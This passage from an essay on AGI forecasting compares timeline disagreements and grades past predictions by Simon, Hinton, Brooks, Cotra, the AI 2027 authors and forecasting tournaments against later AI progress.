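Different definitions explain some of the spread in the table, including part of the gap between the two Metaculus dates, but they don't explain the widest gap among recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. TED-AI has to match the best experts, which is at least as hard. Yet the institute's panel gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, while the AI Futures forecasters think TED-AI may be about that likely before 2028. The panel answered before the METR report, but one report is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 years.

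#### Missing discoveries

Much of that difference could come from disagreement about whether AI still needs a discovery. Forecasts that extend a trend, including those of the AI Futures Project, assume that new ideas will keep arriving at about the rate they have in the past. Suppose someone accepts that present methods will produce human-level AI by the end of 2027 unless a principle is missing. The median date then depends on how likely it is that something is missing and how quickly researchers would find it:

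| Chance that a principle is missing | Median if the yearly chance of finding it is 5% | Median if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Late 2035 | Early 2048 |
| 100% | 2041 | 2062 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can read every trend the same way and still have medians 20 years apart. With a 50% chance that a principle is missing and a 5% yearly chance of finding it, the median is 2027, but there is about a one-in-four chance that human-level AI will not arrive by the end of 2040.

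#### The research loop

Erdil and AI Futures disagree mainly about how much automated AI research will speed up progress. Their targets are similar, since all remote work is much the same as all white-collar work, but Erdil's median is around 2045. AI Futures expects automated research to lead from a SAR to TED-AI within a short time, while Erdil expects a shortage of computing power to slow it down.

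The loop changes the date much less for someone who already expects current trends to continue. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that "something like AGI" was three to four years away if progress continued on trend and one to two years away if it accelerated. He doubted that AI was causing much acceleration. He calculated that if researchers became 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

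*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave a median of about three years to AGI but predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason as Ord. It argued that if AI companies do not reach AGI while they can still rapidly buy more chips, many years of smaller improvements may follow. On this view, human-level AI will probably come either before the slowdown or long after it, so the early 2030s are less likely than the median alone might suggest.

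AI researchers agree more about the order of events than about the timing. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly expected AI to first help with programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural result, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said AI could already improve itself in a repeating loop, while 35% thought this was three to 25 years away.

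## How have sceptical and optimistic forecasts turned out?

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, unless the minority of researchers who think AGI already exists are right. Forecasts of particular abilities, such as winning a mathematics medal or driving a taxi, have sometimes been too early and sometimes too late. Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to the other.

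### Dates for human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That period ended in 1985, so the forecast is already 41 years late. His prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 came true 30 years late.

Optimists still make this mistake, now over shorter periods. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, rates as "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as a system that could prove theorems on a computer as well as he could. His company did not have such a system by then.

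Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. The dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a reason to distrust the newer ones. A popular explanation for the clustering is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important but won't embarrass them during their career.

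Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Armstrong and Sotala had read the label "expert authority" in that column as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. As a result, they counted Brooks, Kurzweil and three others as experts in some entries and as non-experts in others. Both accept the correction.

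Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation, and the groups differed, though they were small. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that 54% of the dates from people working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everyone else. Half of the dates from that last group were more than 75 years away.

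The differences may reflect who makes predictions more than who knows most. AI Impacts suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The database also counted a survey from the early 1970s as one prediction, although the survey covered many computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The common claim that AI researchers have always thought success was 20 years away is more accurate for those who published dates than for the field as a whole.

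#### Why only the optimists have failed so far

Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that gave too early a date can be proved wrong. If it arrives in 2030, a forecast of 2100 will have been wrong by 70 years, a bigger error than Simon's is today, but nobody can show that yet. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that promises about AGI reach so far into an undefined future that people can hardly check them. A forecast that AGI will take hundreds of years is just as hard to check.

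In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The median forecast in AI Impacts' first survey of researchers, in 2016, was 2061. A single result can't do much to confirm or refute a 50% forecast, since arrival in either 2027 or 2031 would be consistent with it. But if human-level AI came by the early 2030s, Legg would have been far closer than most of his colleagues.

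### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Software can now read some kinds of scan about as well as a specialist, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, combine the images with the patient's history and advise other doctors. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had got the timing wrong.

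Forecasts of driverless cars failed more plainly. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for taxi services by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road the next year. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, eventually built a working service. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

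Even Waymo's cars still depend on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, for example, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, suspects that Waymo did not have enough people on duty.

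### Mathematics, benchmarks and revenue

Sceptical forecasters have done worst on tests of what AI can do. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, which included some questions on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chance each group gave to four results that later happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
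|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the people with the best forecasting records had thought it least likely.

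Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

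Forecasts for 2025 were better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
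| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they predicted only about half of what its customers would pay. That is some evidence against the view that AI impresses in tests but is not very useful.

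Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil and Lifland, for example, give very different dates partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does.

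### Forecasters who graded themselves

#### Brooks

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. By mid-2026 he had scored every prediction with a date before 2030, some of them ahead of time, which left 19 open.

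Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is correct if the thing happens in that year, decades later or never. It is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, so it rewards caution. For instance, he predicted that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028. He now thinks it will take much longer, which would make a forecast of 2028 wrong but leave his prediction correct.

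Brooks sometimes predicted too long a wait. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up points before 2032, but Waymo was running such services by 2025. He puts things that seem to have arrived early but don't work as companies had promised in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", and his main example is Waymo's human helpers. He has a point about the helpers, but most passengers would say the taxi had no driver.

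His record on AI research is harder to judge. He predicted that researchers would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success for that forecast. But language models are a form of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. His predictions most relevant to human-level AI are still open. He expects no AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

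#### Cotra

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December the best AI system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the leading model managed about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) accepted that this estimate was very imprecise, but noted that the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, and doubted that METR could build enough tasks to check it.

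*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, scores ten of her other predictions as of August. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got a perfect score. She had given it a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests, and no system had come close. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But she didn't think she should automatically raise her odds of an intelligence explosion, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

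Planned Obsolescence reports that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

#### AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its story *AI 2027* with events at the end of the story's first year. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast, and puts the overall pace at about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. The story had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Part of that shortfall may come from the benchmark, because OpenAI later found that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

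The authors got 0.65 by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions directly gives 0.75. The authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. They concede that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

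Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, so progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace means that forecast was too early. At that pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. On one important measure, progress has since nearly caught up with the scenario, in which AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November the authors estimated a real speed-up of about 1.7, based on METR's report on Anthropic.

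#### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model by 2023 and to earn it back, and they did. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* quotes him as saying that reality was closer to the story than even he had expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

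One reader checked 35 of the scenario's statements about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or unclear and seven wrong. Seven of the nine statements about 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the 16 about 2024, a decline one would expect as a forecast reaches further ahead.

People now cite this scenario because its predictions did well, and they have forgotten most of the other scenarios written at the time. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

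### Surprise and missing discoveries

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons, since physicists were firing particles at nuclei, most missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. No refinement of that method would have made it a practical source of power. But researchers discovered fission five years later, and a reactor was running within ten years of his remark.

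Rutherford's forecast was wrong even though he was right that physicists lacked a principle. Sceptics who think AI lacks a principle could make the same mistake. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, as they have been for fusion. Even people who foresee a discovery may be unable to say when it will produce results. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

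High benchmark scores do not refute every claim that AI still needs new discoveries. A sceptic may think that AI will master everything a computer can grade and still be unable to learn a job over several years, and an Olympiad gold medal is consistent with that view. The medal does contradict anyone who predicted that neural networks could never do such mathematics, and naming a different missing ability after each success does not make that prediction correct.

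The 2022 tournament gives a rough measure of how much repeated surprise should count. The experts had given the Olympiad result 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives

3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 65.

The results favour those who expected faster progress. They would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same few advances improved all the scores, so the true figure is much lower and may be closer to that of a single result. Williams, himself a sceptic, accepts that the record on AI's abilities seems to favour the people he calls "the crazy AI people" over many of their critics.

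A forecast date that keeps moving in the same direction is another warning sign, because forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033, which suggests that they had been adjusting too little. The date has hardly moved since then, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so their revisions do not show the same pattern.

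A more direct test is due in 2030. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.
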